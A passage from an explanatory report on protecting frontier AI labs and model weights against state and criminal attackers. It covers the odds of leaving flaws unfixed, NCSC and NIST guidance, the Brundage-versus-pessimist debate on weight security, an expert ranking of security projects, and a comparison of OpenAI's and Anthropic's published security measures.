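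Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, as the Hacktron case showed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* acknowledges that the people who maintain software are receiving more reports of flaws but have no more time to deal with them. Nevo expects defenders to adopt AI more slowly than attackers because defenders have to test changes, get approval and coordinate with others. To gain time, OpenAI and Cisco released a tool in November 2026 that lets AI agents block attacks on a known flaw while defenders test the permanent fix.

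Fixing most flaws isn't enough against an attacker with good tools. Suppose a lab's internet-facing systems have 100 flaws and the attacker's AI has a 50% chance of finding each one. If the lab fixes 90 of them, the attacker has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one of the other ten, and even fixing 99 only lowers the chance to 50%. A lab may do better to take most of those systems off the internet, since removing a forgotten forum is easier than continuing to find the flaws in it.

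The NCSC gives similar advice. Its recommendations, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, include removing unnecessary internet access, fixing flaws within hours and taking old systems offline. They also include continuous monitoring, a way to isolate compromised systems, and tested backups. Haigh says the advice isn't new, only more urgent. He adds that the AISI results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, so detection may still work.

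### Two views on stopping a state

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, calls people "security doomers" if they think labs can't stop a sophisticated state from stealing AI systems, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he accepts much of their argument. He agrees that attackers need to succeed only once, that AI depends on a huge number of suppliers, and that a company that is alone in adopting strict security will fall behind its competitors.

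Brundage thinks a narrower goal is realistic: protecting the weights of the most important models and accepting that many algorithmic secrets will leak. Almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, so a data centre could serve millions of people while releasing the weights only if several people agree. He compares this to the private keys that protect internet traffic, which companies use constantly and rarely lose. Governments could fund some of the research so that one company doesn't bear all the cost.

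Under this plan, security only has to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. This works well against a rival with plenty of chips, since training costs are rising, but less well against a country that is short of them.

One former security professional is much more pessimistic, and thinks no lab can have an 80% chance of protecting a file that is in use against a state's top-priority operation for two years. They don't think any measures would achieve this, including RAND's level 5, short of never creating the file. They also doubt that labs would ever adopt the level 5 rules on isolated networks and trusted suppliers. In their experience, organisations that hear what real security requires tend to do something much weaker and treat it as equivalent.

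They would rather labs prepared for the consequences of theft, but they doubt labs will, because doing so means admitting that prevention will probably fail. They don't estimate how likely theft would be with good security. If strong measures gave a lab even a 50% chance of keeping its weights from being stolen for two years, that could be very valuable when models lose much of their value within months.

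Most of Brundage's plan is inner barriers, so he could be right about the weights even if states get into every lab's office network. The pessimist's prediction about adoption is easier to test. Brundage himself wrote that companies were doing as much as they thought they could afford, and that this wouldn't stop sophisticated states.

### How institutions divide the effort

Official guidance and expert rankings mostly combine prevention with detection and recovery. The 2021 edition of NIST's requirements, SP 800-172, sets out a strategy with three parts:

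- A penetration-resistant architecture gives attackers fewer chances to get in and stay in.
- Damage-limiting operations help an organisation detect successful attacks and limit their effects.
- Designing for cyber resiliency lets it keep working through an attack, recover and adapt.

NIST presents these as parts that support one another. It doesn't say how to split a budget between them.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) come closer to a ranking in *AI Security Priorities*. They interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored a list of possible projects. Seven more experts judged how hard each project would be. The paper lists the top ten projects for importance and the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which measures importance against the effort required and how much others are already doing. The table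 sorts the projects most relevant to theft by what they would do for a lab.

| Purpose | In the top ten for importance | In the top ten for cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage attacks | National deterrence strategy (1st) | – |
| Prevent entry | AI that writes more secure code (5th) | Government background checks for sensitive staff (10th) |
| Strengthen inner barriers | Permissions for AI agents (3rd), confidential computing (4th), a tamper-proof module for weights (8th) | – |
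| Detect attacks and recover | Sharing information about threats and incidents (2nd) | Plans for responding to incidents (3rd), sharing information (6th) |
| Test overall security | Audits of AI companies and systems (7th) | Standards for simulated attacks (2nd) |

Barriers around the weights score well for importance but don't make the cost-effectiveness list, probably because they are hard to build. Incident planning makes the cost-effectiveness list but doesn't score well for importance. This somewhat supports the idea that a lab can improve its response more cheaply than its hardware, but neither list includes scheduled rebuilds or staff rotation. Many of the projects are also for governments or the whole industry, so a single lab can't use the rankings to decide what to fund next.

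The paper discloses conflicts of interest. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells simulated attacks and security audits to AI labs, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's staff helped design the method. The second most cost-effective project, standards for simulated attacks, would expand Irregular's market. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether these interests had affected the method or the recommendations.

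The labs' own statements are harder to compare. Brockman's post from August 2026 describes what OpenAI does but doesn't commit the company to a standard. Anthropic described its measures in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protection for Claude Opus 4, and said they were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

| | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | AI checks new code and looks for routes an attacker could use | Only approved programs run on employees' devices |
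| Inner barriers | Isolated networks, minimal permissions and several independent controls | Two people must approve access to weights; limits on outgoing data |
| Detection | AI examines almost all alerts first | Monitoring alongside the preventive controls |
| Recovery | Limited automatic responses, with people making the most important decisions | Nothing specific |

Google DeepMind sets an overall security level rather than listing measures for each purpose. Nevo wrote in 2025 that the company planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level doesn't cover crime syndicates or insiders. He also criticised OpenAI's then-current framework for making no concrete security commitments, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Labs revise these documents often, so the details may have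 changed.

None of these statements includes a security budget or a breakdown of spending on prevention, detection and recovery. They also don't cover how long past intruders stayed or how often the labs rebuild their systems. The closest figure is from Brockman, who told an audience that OpenAI moved 25% of its production engineers to security work after the July incidents. According to Mint, he said they found and fixed "a number of serious issues", but the report doesn't include how many engineers moved or how long they did security work.
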